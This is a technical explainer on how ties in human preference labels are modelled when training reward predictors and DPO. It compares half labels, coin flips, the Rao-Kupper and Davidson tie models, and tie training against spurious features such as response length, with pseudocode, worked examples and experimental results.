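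The encoding treats ten ties the same as a five-five split, although one might expect the ties to be stronger evidence for equal scores, since the split could easily have come out six-four. In both cases, the loss rises equally steeply as the difference between the scores moves away from zero, so other training data can pull the scores apart just as easily.

### Other ways to record a tie

In a dataset of chosen and rejected responses, which can't store a half label, a tie can be recorded as two entries, one with each response as the winner. Their combined loss equals the tie loss if each entry has half the normal weight, but at full weight every tie counts twice.

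Another option is to choose one of the two responses by coin flip and record it as strictly preferred. The loss is then −log σ(Δ) or −log σ(−Δ) with equal probability, so on average it equals the tie loss. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that labellers who have no tie button make this random choice themselves when two responses are tied.

These methods give the following results for the ten answers above:

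| Treatment of the two ties | Votes | Fitted probability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half labels | 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Two entries each, at half weight | 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Two entries each, at full weight | 8–4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Coin flips (50% chance) | 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Coin flips (25% chance) | 8–2 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Coin flips (25% chance) | 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Dropped | 6–2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

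Labelling each tie with a coin flip splits the wins evenly on average, but the split can be uneven in any particular dataset. When the two scores are equal, a half label produces no gradient, whereas a coin flip produces a gradient of size 0.5 that pushes the scores apart in a random direction. These errors tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, but a large network may memorise some of them first.

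Liu and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. At any fixed gap, the loss is a straight-line function of μ(1), so any two labelling schemes with the same average label for each pair have the same expected loss. The result also covers finer scales, where "slightly better" might become 0.75. To compare the schemes on a limited amount of data, they used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. This complexity is never higher for labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 than for strict labels with the same average. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that what a model learns from its training data will hold for new data, but the theorem does not quantify the benefit.

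Their experiment used a strong existing reward model to estimate a preference probability for each training pair. They then drew labels at random under two schemes, one with only strict labels and one that also had half labels, so that both had that probability as their average. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, half labels raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 76.7% to 80.2% and that of a small Gemma model from 82.4% to 85.8%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, smaller than the variation between runs.

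Human answers might not have the same average under both schemes. The two people who called a tie in the example may both lean slightly towards the first response, perhaps because it is longer. If the interface had forced them to choose, the count would have been 8–2 and the gap 1.39, compared with 0.85 for half labels. So a half label is equivalent to a coin flip, but may not be equivalent to the choice a labeller would have made without a tie button. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers what share of the population each answer stands for, which might bring their answers closer to the assumption, but they did not test this on people.

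### Allowing for random answers

Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, so they replaced σ(Δ) with 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ). They meant this correction to limit the damage from mistakes, but it also limits a tie's effect on training when the gap Δ is large. Ibarz and colleagues used the same correction.

With the plain curve, one of the two outcomes becomes less probable as the gap between the scores widens, so the tie loss grows without limit. The correction keeps both probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the tie loss levels off at −½ log 0.95 − ½ log 0.05, or 1.52. Once the loss is nearly flat, its gradient is almost zero and the tie hardly changes the scores.

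| Gap | Tie loss, plain | Push, plain | Tie loss, corrected | Push, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 0.49 | 1.47 | 0.05 |

The corrected push is strongest at a gap of about 2 and weakens at larger gaps, falling to about a tenth of the plain push at a gap of 5. The weaker push helps if the labeller pressed "tie" by mistake. But if the clips really are equally good and the predictor is wrong, the tie does little to correct the predictor.

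The effect on ties seems to be a by-product, because the assumed careless labeller picks one of the two clips at random and so never produces a tie. Strict answers that contradict a wide gap are weakened in the same way. At a gap of 5, a vote for the lower-scoring clip produces a gradient of magnitude 0.11 instead of 0.99.

The correction also changes the fit when people disagree, because it counts some of the disagreement as carelessness. In the ten-answer example with half labels, 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ) has to equal 0.70, so σ(Δ) is 0.72 and the gap Δ is 0.96 instead of 0.85.

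If labellers answer at random 10% of the time, they will be wrong about 5% of the time when one clip is obviously better, since half of their random picks will be right. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of human labels, so the 10% assumption was about right or somewhat low. When they added mistakes at these rates to the program's labels, results changed little in most games but got much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

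The correction also raises the minimum loss, because the loss on a strict answer is then at least −log 0.95, or 0.051. With 10% ties, the minimum rises by two thirds, from 0.069 to 0.115. The minimum that Ibarz and colleagues plotted includes only the loss from ties. If their plotted loss included the correction, the correction could explain part of the excess over that minimum in games such as Hero and Q*bert.

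### The procedure in pseudocode

The following pseudocode covers the steps from the button press to the update of the network:

```
records = []
for clip1, clip2, answer in labelled_pairs:
    if answer == "left":     mu1 = 1.0
    elif answer == "right":  mu1 = 0.0
    elif answer == "tie":    mu1 = 0.5
    else:                    continue    # "can't tell": store nothing
    records.append((clip1, clip2, mu1))

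for batch in random_batches(records):
    loss = 0
    for clip1, clip2, mu1 in batch:
        gap = sum(reward(clip1)) - sum(reward(clip2))
        p = 0.05 + 0.9 * sigmoid(gap)
        loss += -mu1 * log(p) - (1 - mu1) * log(1 - p)
    adjust the reward network's weights to reduce loss
```

For language models, `reward` returns one score for a whole response, so the sums aren't needed. For DPO, the gap is the difference between the two DPO scores, and the update changes the language model itself.

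The *preference comparisons* module in imitation computes the gap and the probability in much the same way, but its default rate of random answers is zero. Reproducing the 2017 behaviour requires setting it to 0.1. With the default, the gradient of a tie's loss with respect to the gap grows in magnitude as the gap widens, up to almost 0.5.

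## What tie labels do to the learned reward

A reward predictor fits a strict preference if it scores the preferred item higher. Gaps of 0.1 and 5 both rank the pair correctly, although the wider gap gives a lower loss. The predictor fits a tie only if it gives both items the same score, so a tie rules out more possible rewards than a strict preference does. Which rewards a tie rules out depends on how the two items differ.

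### A reward with two features

Suppose a predictor scores answers only on accuracy and length, with weights a and b. If the first answer is x units more accurate and y units longer than the second, the score gap is ax + by.

| Labeller's answer | Accuracy difference x | Length difference y | Weights that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First preferred | 2 | 1 | 2a + b > 0 |
| Tie | 0 | 3 | b = 0 |
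| Tie | 1 | −2 | a = 2b |

The strict preference restricts the weights a and b to half of the plane, while each tie restricts them to a line. The tie between equally accurate answers shows that length has no value. The other tie implies only that one unit of accuracy is worth two units of length, so a predictor can satisfy it with a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on length, and still reward length. A tie constrains the weighted sum of the differences, and it fixes a single weight only when the two items match on everything else.

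The gradient from a tie also depends on the gap between the two answers' predicted rewards. For example, a predictor might give accuracy a weight of a = 1 and length a weight of b = 0.5. If two tied answers are equally accurate but differ by 2 units of length, the gap is 1, so training reduces the weight on length and leaves the weight on accuracy unchanged. If one answer is 1 unit more accurate but 2 units shorter, the gap is 0 and the tie changes neither weight.

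### How many ties are useful

Christiano and colleagues wrote in a footnote that ties give the predictor significant information "as long as they are not too common". They were discussing ties their program reported on Atari games and did not explain why ties should not be too common.

The two-feature reward suggests one explanation. The two ties in the table require b = 0 and a = 2b, so both weights must be zero and every answer gets the same score. Adding more ties can't change this, because a constant reward fits any set of ties perfectly. Only strict preferences can show whether accuracy is good or bad, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves tied answers tied.

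Common answers are also less informative because they are easier to predict. If labellers are equally likely to choose the first item, the second item or a tie, each answer carries 1.58 bits of information on average. If 90% of answers are ties and the rest are split evenly between the two items, the average is 0.57 bits.

Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties in the training data of language-model reward models, replacing strict pairs with ties so that the total number of pairs stayed fixed. They found that a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model. Since a constant reward can fit a dataset of ties alone, the best mixture should contain both ties and strict pairs, as the 2017 remark implies.

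The theory assumes only that the labels on a pair average to the share of people who prefer the first item, so tied items need not be exactly equal. If that share is 80%, labellers could call a tie 40% of the time and prefer the first item 60% of the time, since a tie counts as 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8.

### How irrelevant features gain weight

Ties are especially useful when people's preferences correlate with something that has no value in itself. For example, if better answers tend to be longer, a predictor trained on them may start to reward length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens and how ties can counteract it. The paper divides features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the training data. Its examples of spurious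 features include length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user.

Their analysis covers DPO with a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and they show that a reward predictor of the same form is a special case. For each strict pair, let d be the list of the winner's features minus the loser's, and let w be the list of weights. The gap in the winner's favour is w·d, the sum of each weight times its difference, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (σ(w·d) − 1)d. When gaps are small, σ(Δ) is close to ½ + Δ/4, so the average gradient is approximately:

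−½μ + ¼Σw

Here μ is the average of d, which measures the winners' average lead on each feature. The matrix Σ contains the averages of the products of the differences, including each difference squared. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the best weights satisfy Σw = 2μ. (DPO has a setting β that controls how strongly it ties the model to the reference model, and the right-hand side becomes 2μ/β.)

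With accuracy and length as the only features, this gives two equations:

A·a + C·b = 2m₁

C·a + B·b = 2m₂

A and B are the average squared differences in accuracy and length, C is the average product of the two differences, and m₁ and m₂ are the winners' average leads in accuracy and length. Solving for the weight on length gives:

b = 2(A·m₂ − C·m₁)/(AB − C²)

Length can therefore gain weight in two ways. One, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, occurs when winners are longer on average, so m₂ is not zero. The other, correlation leakage, occurs when differences in length correlate with differences in accuracy, so C is not zero.

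Suppose A and B are 1, C is 0.5, and winners lead by 0.2 on both accuracy and length. Both features then get a weight of 0.27. If winners led only in accuracy, the weight on length would be −0.27. More accurate answers tend to be longer in this data, so the predictor fits winners that are more accurate but not longer by giving length a negative weight.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero when either condition holds, which allows for an exception. If winners lead by 0.1 in length, the two terms cancel and length gets no weight. Labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model and care only about accuracy would be expected to produce exactly this lead, because accurate answers are often long. This cancellation is consistent with the proof by Pukdee and colleagues that minimising the loss recovers the true choice probabilities when people follow that model.

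A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to give length a lasting weight. Length can keep a weight if labellers also lean slightly towards long answers, or if the predictor has only a noisy measure of accuracy, for which length can partly substitute. Stopping training early can also leave weight on length. When all weights start at zero, each one first moves in proportion to how much winners on average exceed losers on that feature, so length gains weight early even if further training would remove it.

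### Why more strict pairs do not help

The best weights depend only on the averages μ and Σ. More pairs from the same source improve the estimates of these averages but don't change the averages themselves. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance after training into two parts. The first comes from the limited sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred times as much data reduces it about tenfold. The second comes from a change in how the spurious features relate to quality, and it remains however large the sample is.

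A spurious weight does no harm as long as the correlation in the training data holds. In the example with weights of 0.27, the average reward gap in favour of the better answer is 0.11 on the training data. If better answers are later 0.2 units shorter on average instead of 0.2 longer, the length term cancels the accuracy term and the average gap falls to zero.

### How ties reduce the weight

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, and chooses the winner of each pair at random. These pairs can go into the ordinary DPO loss, where the random choice has the same effect on average as a half label. Always choosing the longer response, or always the shorter one, would teach a preference about length.

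Because the winner of each tie is random, the ties favour neither response on average and add nothing to μ. They do increase the average squared difference in length, which appears in Σ, so the loss rises more steeply as the weight on length moves away from zero. The strict pairs still push on that weight as before, but they move it less far. The ties add no curvature for accuracy, because the two responses are equally accurate.

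In the running example, suppose ties make up 30% of the training data and their average squared difference in length is 5.

| Training data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict pairs only | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 70% strict pairs, 30% ties | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Strict pairs only, with length hidden from the predictor | 0.40 | – |

The weight on accuracy rises because the weight on length no longer captures accuracy's effect. If better answers again become 0.2 units shorter instead of longer, the average gap is now 0.06 rather than zero.

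Moya and colleagues ran a version of this calculation with five causal and five spurious features, using the same squared differences and correlation. As they added ties, the causal weights moved towards the values they would have had without any spurious features, and the remaining distance fell to about a fifth. They also derived an upper limit on how much spurious weight remains, for the case where all spurious features vary equally:

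remaining share ≤ αλ/(αλ + (1 − α)s)

Here α is the share of strict pairs in the data, and λ and s are the average squared spurious differences in the strict pairs and the ties, respectively. If 30% of the pairs are ties (α = 0.7), λ = 1 and s = 5, at most 32% of the weight remains. In the two-feature example, 26% remains. A few ties with large spurious differences can reduce the weight as much as many ties with small ones.

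These results assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the score gaps are small enough for a straight line to approximate σ, and that the two responses in each tie are equal, or nearly equal, in real value. The general theorem also assumes that ties do not indirectly strengthen the pull towards spurious features through those features' correlations with the causal ones.

### Tests on neural networks and a language model

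Moya and colleagues checked whether the effect holds without these assumptions by training a small neural network on features that another, fixed network had scrambled together. They tested it on pairs in which the spurious features pointed towards the worse item. With strict pairs only, the network picked the better item about 25% of the time, well below chance, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, though the benefit appeared only with a fairly large training set.

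The way the researchers generated the features makes it less surprising that extra data didn't help. The strongest spurious feature had a noise level of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the causal features, so it predicted quality much better in the training data, and even a perfect learner would have used it.

Their language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which read descriptions of two hotels and chose one for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect quality. In the 5,000 strict training pairs, however, these details had a 0.99 correlation with quality.

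The model was trained with DPO and tested on hotels where the correlation between the seven details and quality was the same as in training, absent or reversed. In the "informative" ties, the two hotels were nearly equal in quality but at opposite extremes on the seven details. In the other ties, the details still correlated with the small difference in quality.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
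| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With 30% ties, a quarter of them informative | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| With 30% ties, a tenth of them informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| With 30% ties, none of them informative | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 23 percentage points without reducing it on familiar hotels. In separate runs, the first 10% of ties gave about half the total gain, and adding more helped less and less.

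The model trained on informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation, possibly because it still put a small weight on the details. When the correlation is reversed, that weight shrinks every gap roughly in proportion, which rarely changes the winner. With no correlation, the details are random and can change the winner when a pair is close.

The researchers added the ties to the strict pairs, so the tie-trained models also saw more data. The extra data can't explain the 10-point difference between informative and uninformative ties, because both groups had the same number of pairs. It could explain part of the gain from 64% to 77%, because no language model in the experiment trained on an equal number of extra strict pairs. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing strict pairs with ties, but they did not test the effect of reversing a known spurious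 correlation.

The hotel experiment is also easier than learning from real preference data because the researchers knew every hotel's true quality and which details were irrelevant, so they could construct nearly perfect ties. Moya and colleagues say nobody yet has a systematic way to construct such ties at scale, and they have not tested the method on naturally occurring preferences.

### Which ties help most

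A tie between two responses that the model already scores equally does not change the model. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to choose a small number of useful ties from a large pool. They first train a model on strict pairs alone, then look at the gap between its scores for the two responses in each tie, because a tie with a wider gap pushes the scores together more strongly.

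Some ties increase a model's overall reliance on spurious features. If a model relies on both length and formatting, for example, a tie that reduces one of these weights can cause the other to grow, because the model still has to fit the strict pairs. The researchers derived a formula for each tie's effect, called its influence, from the tie's gradient and the curvature of the loss. When they added single ties to a simple model and retrained it, the formula correctly predicted in 99.8% of cases whether reliance would rise or fall.

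Computing influence for a language model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried choosing the ties with the widest gaps in either direction. These ties push the model hardest. They also tend to differ in the features the model relies on most, if the ties vary in much the same way as the training data. The researchers proved that if the spurious differences follow a bell curve, this is the best rule on average among those that use only the gaps.

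They compared the rule with random selection on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer response was always preferred, and it usually contained more emojis than the other response in training but fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had its emojis removed. With 500 ties, choosing the widest gaps gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6% for random selection. On the emoji task, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The rule's advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the pool.

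Some datasets already record ties as strict preferences. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to answer questions about a set of documents, using reference answers as the preferred responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference answers on the facts, so these pairs differed only in style. They used a second language model to identify these pairs, then reversed the labels instead of choosing a winner at random.

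The researchers weighted the reversed pairs so that the two groups' effects on style cancelled out. If two pairs in five have a real factual difference, each of the other three gets a weight of −2/3, so the weights add up to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This version made the answers more accurate, while standard DPO did not. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, so the researchers limited how far they trained. A tie with a half label doesn't need this balancing, because it has no effect on training once the two scores are equal.

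### When the tie is a mistake

In these experiments, the researchers built the ties themselves and knew the items were about equally good. But human labellers can answer "tie" because they missed a difference or could not weigh two differences against each other. Neither study of tie training tested such ties, so the effects below are inferences from the equations.

Some labellers can see how long two medical answers are but can't check the facts. They might call a tie between two answers of the same length even though one recommends a dangerous dose. The equations treat accuracy and length in the same way, so a tie like this adds curvature along accuracy and reduces its weight. If the 30% of ties in the earlier example have equal lengths and an average squared difference in accuracy of 5, the two weights swap, with accuracy falling to 0.07 and length rising to 0.37. Length then has about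 five times the weight of accuracy, although the strict pairs haven't changed.

Tie labels that are slightly wrong should do little damage. In one experiment in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, the tied options also differed slightly in their causal features, with an average squared difference of 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious features. The ties still reduced the spurious weights and brought the causal weights closer to their proper values. The paper leaves open how large the causal differences can become before the method stops working.

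Human ties may often be harmless in this way, since people are most likely to miss small differences. But a difference that is hard to see can still matter a lot. A single wrong character can break a program, and a false claim can look as plausible as a true one. Ties from labellers without the relevant expertise are therefore riskier than ties from experts, even if both groups answer "tie" equally often.

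Ties cause a different problem when criteria conflict. Suppose one response is 1 unit more honest and the other is 1 unit kinder, and a labeller who can't choose between them answers "tie". This label fits only if honesty and kindness have equal weights, so the predictor learns an exchange rate that the labeller never endorsed. Now suppose the labeller also answers "tie" when one response is 3 units more honest and the other is 1 unit kinder, which fits only if kindness has three times the weight of honesty. Only weights of zero satisfy both ties, so together they push both weights towards zero, even though the labeller cares about both qualities. Strict answers on other pairs would counteract this, and the final weights would be a compromise.

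Choosing the ties with the widest gaps could make both problems worse. A wide gap on a tie may come from the model relying on something irrelevant or from a real difference that the labeller missed, and the gap alone cannot distinguish the two. Every tie selected in the experiments was correct by construction, but in a pool of human ties, the mistaken ones could be concentrated among those with the widest gaps.

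The 2017 allowance for random answers has the opposite effect, because it reduces the influence of ties on the pairs whose predicted rewards differ most, whether or not those ties are correct. Developers could ask an expert to compare these pairs again before training on them, to avoid choosing between the two approaches without knowing whether the ties are correct.

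## Models that give ties a probability of their own

The Bradley-Terry model gives the answer "tie" a probability of zero, so the cross-entropy loss on a tie would be infinite. Half labels avoid this by replacing each tie with a mixture of two answers that the labeller did not give. The model can then train on ties, but it still can't predict how often people will answer "tie", so nobody can check it against the number of ties in the data.

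Rao and Kupper raised a similar objection in 1967, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that a model without ties is not "making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class". Rao and Kupper's model and one that Roger Davidson published in 1970 each add a tie outcome to the Bradley-Terry model with one extra parameter.

### Two ways to add a tie

Rao and Kupper's model turns the threshold of perception described earlier into a formula. The labeller perceives the score gap Δ plus a random error and compares the result with a threshold, log θ. The labeller picks the first item if the perceived gap is above log θ, picks the second if it is below −log θ, and otherwise calls a tie. With the error distribution that produces the Bradley-Terry curve, the probabilities are:

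P(first) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(second) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(first) − P(second) = (θ² − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

If θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the Bradley-Terry model returns. A higher θ means more ties.

Davidson started from the "choice axiom" of R. Duncan Luce, under which the odds of the first item against the second depend only on the strengths of the two items. In terms of scores, those odds should be exp(Δ), whether or not labellers can also answer "tie". The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson's model keeps it by giving each answer a weight:

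- first item preferred: exp(Δ/2)
- second item preferred: exp(−Δ/2)
- tie: ν

Each answer's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. The ratio of the first weight to the second is always exp(Δ), as the axiom requires. Setting ν to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Setting θ = 2 and ν = 1 makes the two models easy to compare, because both then give two equal items a one-third probability of a tie. The "push" in the table is the size of the gradient from one tie, which narrows the gap.

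| Gap | Chance of a tie, Rao-Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson | Push, half label | Push, Rao-Kupper | Push, Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 15% | 24% | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 7% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

Under Rao-Kupper, the probability of a tie falls much faster as the gap between scores widens, so a tie on a pair with a wide gap moves the scores more. That helps if the predictor is wrong about the pair, but if the labeller pressed "tie" by mistake, it distorts the scores about twice as much as a half label would.

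The formulas also show how strongly a tie pushes the two items' scores together. In the Rao-Kupper model, the chance of a tie is proportional to P(first) × P(second), so a tie adds the same loss as one full vote for each item, apart from a constant that does not affect the scores. In Davidson's model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the square root of that product, so a tie counts as half a vote for each item, just as it does with a half label.

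Half labels treat ten ties and a five-five split as the same evidence. Under Rao-Kupper with a fixed θ, ten ties are twice as strong evidence that the two scores are equal as the split is. Under Davidson with a fixed ν, the ties and the split are equally strong evidence, so giving ties a probability does not by itself make them stronger evidence of equality.

### A true gap of 1

Suppose two responses have a true gap of 1 and a very large number of people compare them. The table shows how people would answer and the gap the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would then learn.

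| How people answer | First | Tie | Second | Learned gap, ties dropped | Learned gap, half labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tie button (Bradley-Terry) | 73.1% | – | 26.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Under Rao-Kupper, when the tie button is added, the first response loses 21% of its votes and the second loses 42%. Labellers who would have picked the worse response often saw only a small difference in its favour, which is now below the threshold, so they answer "tie" instead. The remaining votes are more lopsided, so dropping the ties exaggerates the gap between the responses. Under Davidson, each response loses 31% of its votes and the odds between them don't change, so dropping the ties recovers the true gap.

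Half labels split tied votes equally between the two responses, which is wrong under both models because ties take more votes from the better response. The imbalance is small under Rao-Kupper (15.5 percentage points from the first response and 11.4 from the second) and large under Davidson (22.5 and 8.3), so half labels do worse under Davidson.

Whether dropping ties biases the estimated reward gap depends on why labellers answer "tie". If they do so when they can't perceive a difference, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. If a hurried labeller answers "tie" on every third pair regardless of its content, the ties take the same proportion of votes from both sides, so dropping them loses data but does not bias the gap.

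*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* derives the error that coin flips or half labels cause at any gap when people follow the Rao-Kupper model:

learned gap = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ))]

The second term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). This limit is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.96 when θ is 5. Under the same model, dropping the ties widens the gap by up to log θ, which is 0.69 when θ is 2.

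None of these errors changes which response scores higher, but they widen some gaps between scores by a larger factor than others. When people follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2, for example, dropping ties turns a gap of 1 into 1.31 (31% wider) and a gap of 5 into 5.68 (14% wider). Widening every gap by the same factor would not matter to the policy, but a policy trained on these scores would give slightly too much weight to small improvements compared with large failures.

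### Which model fits people better

The votes on a single pair cannot show which model is right, because both models can fit them exactly. In the earlier example, six people preferred the first response, two preferred the second and two called a tie. The Rao-Kupper model reproduces these shares with a gap of 0.90 and θ = 1.63, while Davidson's model does so with a gap of 1.10 and ν = 0.58. The gap is therefore 23% larger under Davidson's model.

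Enough votes on each of many pairs could show whether Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's is right. The share of ties divided by P(first) × P(second) should be the same for every pair under Rao and Kupper's model, while under Davidson's the divisor should be the square root of that product. A more direct test would be to show the same pairs to two groups of labellers, give only one group a tie button, and check whether the button changes the odds between the two responses.

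### Training language models on ties

Three projects, released as preprints in 2024 or as papers soon after, used these models to train language models. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry curve in DPO with each of the two tie models, in work later published at NeurIPS 2025. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* applied the Rao-Kupper model to both reward predictors and DPO. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the same formulas in a variant of DPO, with α standing for the threshold log θ.

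| Project | Tie model | Where the ties came from | How often equal responses should tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Rao-Kupper (θ = 3) and Davidson (ν = 2) | Inferred from automatic translation scores or from a DPO model's score gaps | 50% |
| *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* | Rao-Kupper (θ = 5 in the main tests) | Simulated by two language models | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | Rao-Kupper (θ = 1.65 in the main tests) | Inferred from equal GPT-4 scores, with one test on human votes | 24% |

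For translation, Chen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ-mt-7b to produce 32 translations of each sentence, and scored each one against a reference translation with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a tie, so half of the training pairs were ties. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a DPO model on human preferences and relabelled the pair with the narrowest score gap for each post as a tie, even though people had picked a winner for each of those pairs.

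The table gives each version's best quality score, with its KL divergence from the reference model in brackets. KL divergence measures how much training has changed the model's output probabilities. Summary quality is the share of comparisons in which another reward model scored the model's summary above a human-written one. The table leaves out one translation model that scored 67.7 by producing text three times as long as the reference.

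| Training | Chinese to English | French to English | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 76.5 (11) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 (18) | 76.4 (9) | 69.5% (71) |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 67.1 (12) | 76.6 (13) | 68.0% (12) |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 (13) | 76.6 (10) | 71.5% (54) |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the Chinese translations worse, but both tie models avoided this. The tie models matched the best DPO result while changing the model less than half as much. On summaries, their advantage appears when the models stay close to the reference. At a distance of about 10, ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 64% of comparisons and the Davidson version won 67%. The three-point difference is about one standard error, because each win rate comes from only 256 summaries.

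The French results show almost no benefit, with quality scores that differ by at most 0.2. The training data contained only about 800 clear pairs and as many ties. Several of the Rao-Kupper models also produced overlong translations, and the best of them scored 86.1 on COMET, a second automatic metric, compared with 86.5 for ordinary DPO.

Training on ties in DPO also keeps the model close to its reference, whichever tie model DPO uses. A DPO score depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, so two responses have equal scores when training has changed both probabilities by the same factor. Training on a tie therefore pushes the model to keep the reference model's odds between the two responses. A separate reward predictor has no reference model, so it may not get this benefit.

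### Recognising ties

The tie models were better at recognising ties in new data. Chen and colleagues tested the translation models on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 ties not used in training, and classified each pair by its most probable outcome. The figures below all use the Rao-Kupper formulas and the lowest β tested, which lets the model move furthest from its reference.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Ties correct | Score gap on ties (mean ± standard deviation) |
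| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added | 72% | 62% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 75% | 72% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

A gap of 13 corresponds to near certainty in the Bradley-Terry model, so the standard deviation of 13.2 shows that the DPO model trained only on clear pairs strongly favoured one of two translations with nearly equal BLEURT scores. The average gap was close to zero because the model favoured the slightly better translation about as often as the slightly worse one. A developer who drops ties to get cleaner data may therefore get a model that is overconfident about similar responses. Including ties considerably improved even ordinary DPO.

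However, Chen and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on each tie as a strict preference for the response with the slightly higher score, rather than using half labels as Christiano and colleagues did. On the summaries, they also tried reversing the preference in every tied pair, and the win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%. The direction of these labels therefore seems to have been close to random, which would make them noisier than half labels. The other two projects also compared their methods with models that learned a winner for every tie. All three comparisons therefore show that a tie model does better than training on arbitrary winners, but not how much of that improvement half labels would have provided.

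### How much comes from the ties

The Rao-Kupper model changes training even when the data contain no ties. The loss on a strict preference is −log σ(Δ − log θ), so the winner must lead by an extra log θ to reach the same loss as under Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues point out that an existing variant of DPO with a fixed offset uses the same loss on strict preferences. A gain over ordinary DPO can therefore come from this margin rather than from modelling ties.

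Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they varied the share of ties while keeping the dataset at 20,000 pairs. Their data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 scored for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A pair counted as a tie if both responses had the same score. They trained Mistral-7B and tested it on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which a GPT-4 model scores the answers out of 10.

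| Share of ties | DPO | TODO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO's lead was largest with no ties, and both methods got worse as ties replaced strict preferences. With Llama 3-8B, however, TODO's best score, 6.91, came at 20% ties. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, raising the share of ties from 0% to 20% changed TODO's average by 0.15 percentage points with Mistral and reduced it by 0.05 with Llama. These results are clearer support for adding a margin than for adding ties.

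*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* reports that its method's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every training pair was a tie. DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every score gap is zero, and a tie with a zero gap gives no gradient. If the experiment started this way, training on ties alone never changed the model, and the all-ties result shows only that the reference model beat a model trained on arbitrarily chosen winners.

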